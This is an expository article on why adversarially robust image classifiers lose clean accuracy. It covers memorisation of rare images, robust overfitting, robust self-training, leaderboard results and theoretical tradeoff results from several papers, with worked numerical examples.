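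A network that fails to fit a rare but correctly labelled training image may also misclassify similar images in the test set. Failing to fit a wrong label lowers training accuracy too, but does no obvious harm on new images. An image's memorisation value measures how much more often networks label it correctly when they have trained on it. If networks label an unusual cat correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its memorisation value is 0.6. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, the images that only the robust network got wrong had higher memorisation values than the average for their class. The paper also shows pairs of similar training and test images where the robust network misclassifies both and the ordinary network classifies both correctly.

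These pairs come from a manual search, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure the size of its effect. We don't know how many of the 2.48 points of test accuracy lost at radius 0.25 come from rare images.

### Memorising rare images can also do harm

A network large enough to fit the rare training images too does not guarantee high accuracy or robustness on new ones. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-100. At a radius of 8/255, it reached 100% clean and 99% robust accuracy on the training images, but only about 59% and 24% on the test images.

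Xu and colleagues classify about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training images as atypical because their memorisation values are above 0.15. As training went on, clean accuracy on the related test images rose to nearly 40%, but robust accuracy stayed at about 10%. A rare kind of image may appear only once or a few times in the training set, which Xu and colleagues argue is too few examples to learn robustness from.

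Fitting the atypical images also lowered accuracy on typical ones. A smaller, 18-layer network trained without any atypical images had 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Including all of them reduced these figures to 85% and 44%, despite the extra data. The suggested reason is that some atypical images resemble another class, so training on a plate that looks like an apple, for example, can make the network label apples as plates. Removing atypical images also makes the training set more like the typical test images, which could explain part of the gain. But ordinary training showed no such gain, so the effect seems specific to adversarial training.

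These results fit a pattern called robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues reported in 2020. After the first cut in the learning rate, robust training accuracy keeps rising while robust test accuracy falls. According to Yang and colleagues, early stopping was the only remedy Rice and colleagues tried that helped. Stopping early leaves the network with a higher robust training loss than further training would, but makes it more robust on new images. When robust overfitting occurs, solving Gao and colleagues' lower-level problem more exactly on the training set can therefore make the network less robust on new images.

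*How benign is benign overfitting?* suggests that early stopping may help by ending training before the network fits mislabelled examples. In a small problem built from two MNIST images with added noise, an ordinarily trained network had fitted the correctly labelled examples by iteration 20, but not the mislabelled ones. By iteration 160 it had fitted both, and many more attacks succeeded.

### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

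Clean test error can rise even when every label is correct and the model class contains a perfect predictor. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this for linear regression. The predictor outputs $\theta\cdot x$, the correct target is $\theta^*\cdot x$, and the loss is the squared difference. Among the many $\theta$ that fit the data exactly, they choose the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

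Their example has three coordinates, and the numbers here are chosen for illustration. Let $\theta^*=(1,0,1)$, and let the only training input be $(0,0,1)$, with target 1. The attacker may add $(1,1,-1)$ to an input, which leaves its correct target unchanged and turns the training input into $(1,1,0)$. Suppose that new inputs have uncorrelated coordinates, and that the average square is 1 for the first coordinate and 10 for the second. A predictor with the correct third parameter then has clean error

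$$(\theta_1-1)^2+10\,\theta_2^2 .$$

| Fit | $\theta$ | Output at (0,0,1) | Output at (1,1,0) | Clean error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest norm | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robust, smallest norm | (½, ½, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |
| True parameters | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The altered input shows only that the first two parameters add up to 1. The smallest-norm rule divides this total equally between them. That halves the mistake in the first parameter, but it introduces a mistake of one half in the second, where inputs vary most. If both average squares were 1, the extra point would instead lower the clean error from 1 to 0.5. With average squares $s_1$ and $s_2$ and $\theta_1^*+\theta_2^*>0$, the robust fit is worse exactly when

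$$s_2(\theta_1^*-3\theta_2^*)>s_1(3\theta_1^*-\theta_2^*).$$

Every predictor with $\theta_3=1$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$ has zero robust loss on this training set, so the robust solution set contains both the poor fit and the true parameters. Both also have zero clean training loss, so the upper level of the bi-level problem does not rule out the poor fit.

Raghunathan and colleagues give a formula for the general case. Let $v$ be what the extra data add to the smallest-norm fit, let $w$ be the part of $\theta^*$ that the fit still misses, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of average products of the input coordinates. The ordinary fit's clean error minus the robust fit's is

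$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v .$$

In the example, $v=(½,½,0)$ and $w=(½,-½,0)$, so this is $2.75-4.5=-1.75$. The extra data do no harm if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. They also do no harm if the ordinary and extra points together span every direction, because $w$ is then zero and the fit recovers $\theta^*$.

A tradeoff of this kind should therefore disappear with enough data, unlike one that comes from overlapping classes or too limited a set of networks. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean test error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled images. This supports their explanation but can't show that the gap would reach zero.

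### Robust self-training

Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing information, because they show how inputs vary. Robust self-training first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to label the unlabelled ones. It then trains a second network robustly on both sets.

In the linear example, the second predictor must fit the training point and give the same output before and after the attack. Among the predictors that do both, the method picks the one whose outputs on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary fit's. It therefore minimises $\theta_1^2+10\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, which gives $\theta=(10/11,\,1/11,\,1)$ and a clean error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the method's clean error is never higher than the ordinary fit's, and its robust error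 equals its clean error.

On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images, a radius of 8/255 and a 20-step attack.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean test accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | no | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | no | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
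| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

With adversarial training in the second step, the method raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points. The unlabelled images also help ordinary training, so the fair comparison is with ordinary self-training, which still has 4.6 points higher clean accuracy than the adversarial version.

### Networks that are robust only near their training images

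In all these CIFAR-10 experiments, robust accuracy suffers much more than clean accuracy on new images. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain how a network can robustly memorise its training set, classify new unaltered images well and still fail on new images under attack. Take an accurate but fragile classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ for two classes, and override it near the training points:

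$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\varepsilon \text{ for some training point } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Inside the training balls, this classifier withstands every attack. Elsewhere it has both the accuracy and the fragility of $f_{\text{clean}}$.

The representation theorem of Li and Li assumes that inputs are bounded, that the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and that some network with a number of parameters polynomial in the input dimension $n$ is accurate but not robust. A ReLU network can then approximate $f$ with

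$$\mathrm{poly}(n)+\tilde O(Nn)$$

parameters, where $N$ is the number of training points and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, $Nn$ is about 154 million. By contrast, some distributions that meet the same assumptions require a number of parameters exponential in $n$ for low robust error on new data. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that natural images are such a distribution.

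The theorem also needs the training balls to miss a substantial share of the altered images that fool $f_{\text{clean}}$, a condition that Li and Li leave out. If only two inputs could occur, for example, a training set containing both would make $f$ robust everywhere. The omitted condition is plausible for images with thousands of pixels.

In CIFAR-10 experiments, larger networks came close to robust memorisation. Widening a 34-layer network by factors of 2, 5 and 10 raised robust training accuracy from 64.19% to 79.82%, 97.37% and 99.57%, respectively. The reported gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large at first and narrowed only in the largest networks.

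A size bound doesn't tell us which network training will find, so Li and Li also analyse gradient descent on artificial data. Each input consists of several patches. One contains a signal, $\alpha y w^*$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $w^*$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The others contain random noise with no component along $w^*$. Their result rests on these assumptions:

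- The network has two layers, a width proportional to $N$, fixed output weights and an activation of $\max(0,z)^q$ with $q$ odd.
- The attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$, with a radius just below $\alpha$.
- The signal is stronger than the noise, and training takes many small steps on a weighted sum of clean and robust logistic loss.

Early in training, the network learns enough of the signal to classify unaltered inputs. An attack removes nearly all of the signal, so learning more of it does little to lower the robust loss. The network then memorises the noise in each training example, which the attacker can't change. On a new input under attack, the signal is almost gone and the noise differs from what the network memorised. The clean test error and robust training error therefore approach zero, while the robust test error is at least about one half. Training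 causes this failure, rather than the data or the class of networks, because a network that used only the direction $w^*$ would have no robust errors.

Li and Li's simulation ended with 100% clean and robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But Li and Li set both the signal strength and the radius to 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely. No classifier could have a robust error below one half on new inputs under those settings, so the simulation can't show that training missed a robust solution.

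This account explains why robust accuracy drops so far on new images, but not why clean accuracy also drops. Robust memorisation need not reduce clean test accuracy, since the network in the representation theorem robustly memorises its training set and still makes almost no mistakes on new clean data. The drop in clean accuracy depends on which of the many robust memorisers training finds, as in the linear example.

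### Clean and robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack. These CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255 come from its late-2020 listing and are now history.

| Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | no | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training (2018) | no | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES (2019) | no | 84.92 | 53.08 |
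| Robust self-training (2019) | yes | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | no | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | yes | 91.10 | 65.87 |

The two WideResNet-70-16 networks have the same architecture, but the one trained with extra data is 5.8 points more accurate on unaltered images and 8.7 points more accurate under attack, as one would expect if a shortage of data causes much of the loss.

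RaWideResNet-70-16, a 2023 design trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, has since reached 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy. In a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a smaller network from 2023 with slightly higher clean accuracy, 93.69%, but lower robust accuracy, 63.89%. Small networks remain well behind. In a comparison in *Robust Alignment* (2026), an 18-layer network trained with AWP, an established robust training method, reaches 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 54.10% and 25.16% on CIFAR-100.

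RaWideResNet-70-16 loses only 1.5 points of clean accuracy compared with RobustBench's ordinary network, but that ordinary network is no longer a good baseline. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses one with 99.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which raises the loss to 6.2 points. Differences in architecture could explain some of this, but *VanillaBench* still finds a substantial loss when it compares robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, however, some of its robust networks match or exceed the reference network's clean accuracy.

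## Tradeoffs that come from the data distribution

Extra data narrows the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks, but it hasn't closed the gap on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. To ask what would remain with unlimited data, we can state the bi-level problem for the distribution $\mathcal D$ itself:

$$\min_{\theta\in S_{\mathcal D}} C_{\mathcal D}(\theta),\qquad\text{where}\qquad S_{\mathcal D}=\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta\in\Theta}R_{\mathcal D}(\theta).$$

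This setting has no training sample, so any tradeoff must come from the distribution, the class of networks or the loss, rather than from overfitting. We can isolate the distribution by allowing every possible classifier and using a loss that counts mistakes. The lowest clean error is then the Bayes error, achieved by the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label.

### Zero robust error on a distribution

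A robust memoriser rules out a tradeoff in errors on a training set. Its counterpart for the whole distribution is a classifier with zero robust error, which gives the correct label throughout the ball around almost every input that can occur. If the class contains such a classifier, robustness requires no loss of accuracy, for the same reason as on a training set.

Ignoring inputs of probability zero, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust only if each input has a single possible label and the classes are at least twice the perturbation radius apart. If they are more than twice that radius apart, the nearest-point rule of Yang and colleagues is such a classifier.

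However, classes can touch without causing a tradeoff. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the label is positive above 0.5, and $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.25. Each negative input within $2\varepsilon$ of 0.5 forms a pair with the positive input $2\varepsilon$ to its right. The attacker can move both to their midpoint, so any classifier fails on at least one input in each pair, and the robust error is at least $2\varepsilon$. Every threshold from $0.5-\varepsilon$ to $0.5+\varepsilon$ achieves this minimum. The threshold at 0.5 also has zero clean error, so minimising robust error requires no loss of clean accuracy.

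A threshold at $0.5+\varepsilon$ is just as robust, but its clean error is $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training could return this threshold even with unlimited data, so the upper level of the bi-level problem is still needed to select an equally robust threshold with lower clean error.

### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a distribution on which no classifier avoids the tradeoff. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

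With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $2\eta=0.06$ can shift the mean of every weak feature to $-0.03y$, its mean under the other label. The average then has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The same attacker can barely change $x_1$, so a classifier that uses only the sign of $x_1$ has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

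Tsipras and colleagues prove that, at any radius of at least $2\eta$, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The bound follows from comparing attacked inputs with clean ones. Let $a$ be a classifier's clean error rate when $x_1$ agrees with the label and $b$ its rate when $x_1$ disagrees. The clean error is $pa+(1-p)b$. After the attack, an input whose $x_1$ agrees with its label looks exactly like a clean input of the other class whose $x_1$ disagrees. The classifier gets the attacked input right only when it would get that clean input wrong, which happens at rate $b$. By the same reasoning, when $x_1$ disagrees with the label, the classifier is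 correct under attack at rate $a$. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore at most $pb+(1-p)a$. Since $p\ge 1/2$, that accuracy is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the clean error.

We can also solve the bi-level problem for this distribution. Clean accuracy and accuracy under this attack add up to at most

$$1+(2p-1)(b-a)\le 2p ,$$

and robust accuracy can't exceed either of them, so it is at most $p$. A classifier that reaches $p$ must have a clean accuracy of exactly $p$ as well. For any radius from $2\eta$ up to 1, but not including 1, the sign of $x_1$ achieves this, so every classifier in $S_{\mathcal D}$ has 95% clean accuracy. The Bayes classifier combines all the features and reaches about 99.95%. The accuracy cost is just under 5 percentage points and the spread is zero, so choosing more carefully among the most robust classifiers gains nothing.

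The result depends on how large the attack radius is relative to the features. At a radius of $2\eta$, the attacker can make the weak features look exactly as they would under the other label, and the only feature that remains useful is wrong 5% of the time. At a quarter of that radius, the average of the weak features would still have the right sign 93.3% of the time under attack. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. The definition of robust error is also somewhat questionable here, because it keeps the original label fixed even though the attack usually makes the other label more probable.

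The construction's main assumption may fail for natural images. People classify them accurately, and researchers choose attack radii small enough that people shouldn't notice the change. If so, an accurate and robust classifier already exists for images. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than trained models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore, so there could still be a tradeoff in the last few points of accuracy. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may still depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when robust training removes them. This second response would explain the drop in practice, but it is about the models we know how to train rather than the data distribution.

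In their experiments, adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks improved clean test accuracy when the training set was small, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. A tradeoff in the distribution would produce this pattern. But the evidence on what happens with more data is mixed, because Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images.

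### When every accurate predictor is sharp

The construction above uses one particular distribution. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, looks for a condition that applies to any distribution and any class of predictors. The idea is that robustness requires giving up some accuracy if no predictor with close to the lowest clean loss in the class is smooth.

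Let the predictor $f$ output a list of class probabilities. Its "mean local sharpness factor" is

$$L_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(X+\Delta)-f(X)\|_1^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. This is the largest squared change in output within the ball, averaged over inputs. For cross-entropy, Bahmani proves that

$$C_{\mathcal D}(f)+R_{\mathcal D}(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac16\max\big\{L_\varepsilon(f),\ \mathbb E\|Y-Y'\|_1^2\big\}.$$

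The label $Y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $Y'$ is a second, independent draw of the label for the same input. The second term measures how ambiguous the labels are. It doesn't depend on the radius, so it limits accuracy as much as robustness. The same inequality holds for regression when the loss is half the squared error.

For classification errors, the left side is at least the probability that the predicted label changes somewhere in the ball. If the classifier predicts two different labels within a ball, at least one of them is wrong, so the input counts as a robust mistake. Robust error alone is therefore at least that probability, which is a slightly stronger result than Bahmani states.

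The inequality concerns a single predictor, so showing a tradeoff between predictors takes one more step. Suppose every network with clean loss of at most $c$ has a sharpness of at least $\ell$. Then each of these networks has a robust loss of at least $\ell/6-c$. If some other network has a robust loss below $\ell/6-c$, none of these networks belongs to $S_{\mathcal D}$, so the bi-level solution has a clean loss above $c$. If no such network exists, the inequality shows only that good robustness is unattainable, not that it requires giving up accuracy.

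Such a network exists in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. An attack on a network with very low clean cross-entropy usually lowers the probability it gives the correct label from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The network's sharpness is therefore close to 4, the largest possible value, and its robust cross-entropy must be at least roughly 0.6. A classifier that gives 95% probability to the label indicated by $x_1$ has a robust cross-entropy of about 0.20. The 0.6 bound is loose, since the accurate network's true robust cross-entropy is much higher, but it is enough to prove the tradeoff.

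In linear regression, the tradeoff depends on the attack radius. Let the target be $\theta^*\cdot X$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, with uncorrelated input coordinates of variance 1. An $\ell_2$ attack of radius $\varepsilon$ can shift the output of the best predictor by $\varepsilon\|\theta^*\|_2$. When this shift is much larger than $\sigma$, and the noise is small compared with the signal, no linear predictor has both its clean and robust losses near the noise level. A small tradeoff exists even when the shift is smaller, because shrinking the predictor's weights slightly from $\theta^*$ lowers the robust loss in proportion to the step but raises the clean loss only in proportion to its square.

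For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Bahmani concludes that the tolerable radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. Bahmani takes the largest value of $\|v\|_2^2/\|v\|_1^2$ to be $1/d$, but that is the smallest value, and the largest is 1. The conclusion holds if the signal is spread evenly over many coordinates, as the weak features are in the previous example, but not if a single coordinate carries the whole signal.

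The data distribution also affects how smooth an accurate predictor can be. Bahmani considers the ratio of how much a predictor's output varies across the distribution to how much it varies within the attack balls. If this ratio is small for every predictor in the model class, any predictor that varies enough to predict the labels must also change substantially under attack. If the label classes are more than twice the attack radius apart, a flexible predictor can separate them while staying constant within every ball, which makes its ratio infinite.

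### How far the decision boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bound how much robustness can change the best classifier. They allow every two-class classifier and compare the region that the Bayes classifier labels positive with the region that a classifier that minimises robust error labels positive. They measure the difference by the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region, within a fixed bounded part of the input space.

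They weight each class's density by how common the class is, and assume the following:

- Both densities are continuous, and at every input at least one of them is positive.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the densities change at a limited rate, and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.
- The boundary may have corners but not cusps.

Under these assumptions the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. If the boundary is also smooth, in the sense that its direction changes at a limited rate, the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. (For norms such as $\ell_\infty$, "smooth" has a different meaning, which admits certain polygons.)

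To see why the boundary moves at all, let negative inputs have density $4(0.05-x)$ between −0.45 and 0.05, and positive inputs density $0.2+x$ between −0.2 and 0.8. The densities are equal at 0, so the Bayes classifier puts its threshold there. Moving a threshold $t$ to the right protects negative inputs near $t-\varepsilon$ and exposes positive ones near $t+\varepsilon$. The robust error is lowest when the negative density at $t-\varepsilon$ equals the positive density at $t+\varepsilon$, which gives $t=0.6\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the errors are:

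| Threshold | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.500% | 5.125% |
| 0.03 | 2.725% | 4.900% |

Pairing inputs that lie $2\varepsilon$ apart, as in the uniform example, shows that no classifier has a robust error below 4.9% and that every classifier that reaches this minimum agrees with the threshold at 0.03. Any network that reaches it therefore loses 0.225 percentage points of accuracy. The threshold moves because the negative density falls four times as steeply as the positive density rises; with equal slopes it would stay at 0. In higher dimensions the curvature of the boundary also matters, because the band just outside a curved boundary has a different volume from the band just inside.

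The general proof supposes that the classifier's positive region reaches a point at distance $D$ beyond the Bayes boundary, and relabels a ball of radius about $D/2$ around that point as negative. This helps because negative inputs are more common there by an amount proportional to $D$. It also does harm proportional to $\varepsilon d/D$ in $d$ dimensions, because attacks can now succeed on positive inputs in a shell around the ball. The benefit exceeds the harm once $D$ is larger than a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, so the most robust classifier's positive region can't extend that far. With a smooth boundary, the ball can be much larger than $D$, which reduces the harm and gives the faster rate.

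We can use the densities to convert the distance bounds in these theorems into bounds on clean error. The densities are equal on the Bayes boundary, so a strip of width $D$ beside it contributes an excess clean error of order $D^2$. If the two classifiers disagree only within such a strip, the loss of clean accuracy is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for smooth boundaries and $\varepsilon$ for boundaries with corners. In the one-dimensional example, halving the radius to 0.025 reduces this loss by three quarters, to about 0.056 points.

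The finite-sample version trains on $n$ random examples and labels only those points. It assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded region where both classes have density above some positive constant everywhere, so any input could carry either label. The same rates hold with high probability if $n$ is large enough. When $d$ is above 2, and ignoring constants and logarithms, $n$ must be of order $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ for the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate and slightly more than $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ for the $\varepsilon$ rate. With ten input dimensions and a radius of 0.1, these are $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$ examples. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images and a radius of 8/255, even the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate needs around $10^{6900}$.

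An earlier bound by Morris and Murray had the rate $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is almost 1 for images at any usual radius. The new rates don't depend on the dimension, but their constants do. In the smooth case the constant is typically proportional to $d$, and $d\varepsilon$ is about 96 for CIFAR-10. Images with pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$, so the bound is informative for CIFAR-10 only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

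### Gaussian classes and linear transformers

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, finds a tradeoff in a transformer that learns each new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. A transformer is a network that combines information from different positions in a sequence. The linear version studied here omits the softmax that normally weights those positions. The prompt contains labelled examples of a two-class task, followed by an unlabelled query. The attacker may alter only the query, by a limited $\ell_2$ distance.

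Within a task, the inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This arrangement is rotated at random for each task, so the network must infer the rotation from the examples. Kumano assumes that the network has enough layers and that the attack radius is smaller than the length of $\mu$, since a stronger attacker could cancel the difference between the classes.

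After adversarial training on $T$ tasks with $N$ examples each, the network's robust error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could reach by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T+1/N$, which goes to zero as $T$ and $N$ grow. The clean error, however, stays above the Bayes error by a positive constant whenever the radius is positive and $\mu$ has components along directions in which $\Sigma$ has at least two different variances.

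The reason is that the two goals require different weights. Without an attack, the best classifier takes the sign of $h\cdot x$ with $h=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on features with little variance. Under attack, the best weights are

$$h_\tau=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \tau\|h_\tau\|_2=\text{attack radius}.$$

The number $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the radius. Adding it to every variance makes the low-variance features less attractive.

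For example, let the means be 2 and 0.4, the variances 1 and 0.04, and the radius 0.5. Without an attack, each feature is equally informative, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero. But the attacker can more than cancel the second mean. These figures follow from Kumano's formulas:

| Classifier | Weights | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | (2, 10) | 0.23% | 15.3% |
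| Best under attack | (1.63, 1.51) | 0.99% | 4.8% |

Accuracy drops by about three quarters of a percentage point. At a radius of 0.05, the drop is about 0.004 points, consistent with the geometric result, whose assumptions this distribution satisfies. If both variances were equal, the two sets of weights would point in the same direction at every radius. This would be another example with no tradeoff even though zero robust error is impossible, here because the two normal distributions overlap everywhere.

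Kumano proves that $h_\tau$ is the best direction for robustness, and that no other linear direction matches it. The proof also extends to nonlinear classifiers. Suppose the attacker always moves the input by $-y\tau h_\tau$, where $y$ is the label. The attacked classes are again normal, with means $\pm\Sigma h_\tau$, and the best classifier for them is the sign of $h_\tau\cdot x$. Any classifier that disagrees with it on a set of positive probability does worse against this attack, so its robust error is higher too. Every classifier in $S_{\mathcal D}$ therefore makes the same predictions almost everywhere, and a nonlinear network can't avoid the loss of accuracy.

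Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on two-class image tasks whose classes were absent from training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the variation between runs, and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. Training used finite data, so the drops in clean accuracy could have causes other than the one in the theorem.

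### What a larger network would change

The four results hold different things fixed.

| Result | Distribution | Predictors | What it measures | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | One strong feature, many weak ones | All classifiers | Clean and robust error | None |
| Bahmani | Any | A chosen class | Squared error, cross-entropy or error | May remove the tradeoff |
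| Morris and colleagues | Two classes with regular densities | All classifiers | Distance between regions | None |
| Kumano | Two normal classes, equal covariance | Linear transformers | Error after training on a smooth loss | None |

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so a more flexible class cannot avoid the tradeoff in their construction, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The theorem is also compatible with the bound of Morris and colleagues, which concerns a fixed distribution as the radius shrinks, whereas the construction needs a radius of at least $2\eta$.

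Only Bahmani's condition depends on the class of predictors. A larger class can remove the tradeoff if it adds some that are both accurate and smooth, as rounding did in Nakkiran's example with many weak coordinates.

The choice of loss matters less in these two results than it did on training sets. For Kumano's normal classes, minimising the robust version of a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, gives the same direction as minimising robust error. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers trained with a hinge-type loss. The ordinary minimiser has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while the robust minimiser has accuracy $p$ on both.

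It is not known which of these distributions natural images resemble. If the separation that Yang and colleagues measured in samples holds for all images that can occur, a large enough network has no tradeoff in errors, though it might have to be impractically large. If images at the boundary between two classes are closer together than that, or people disagree about their labels, making a network robust could still lower its accuracy, whatever its size.
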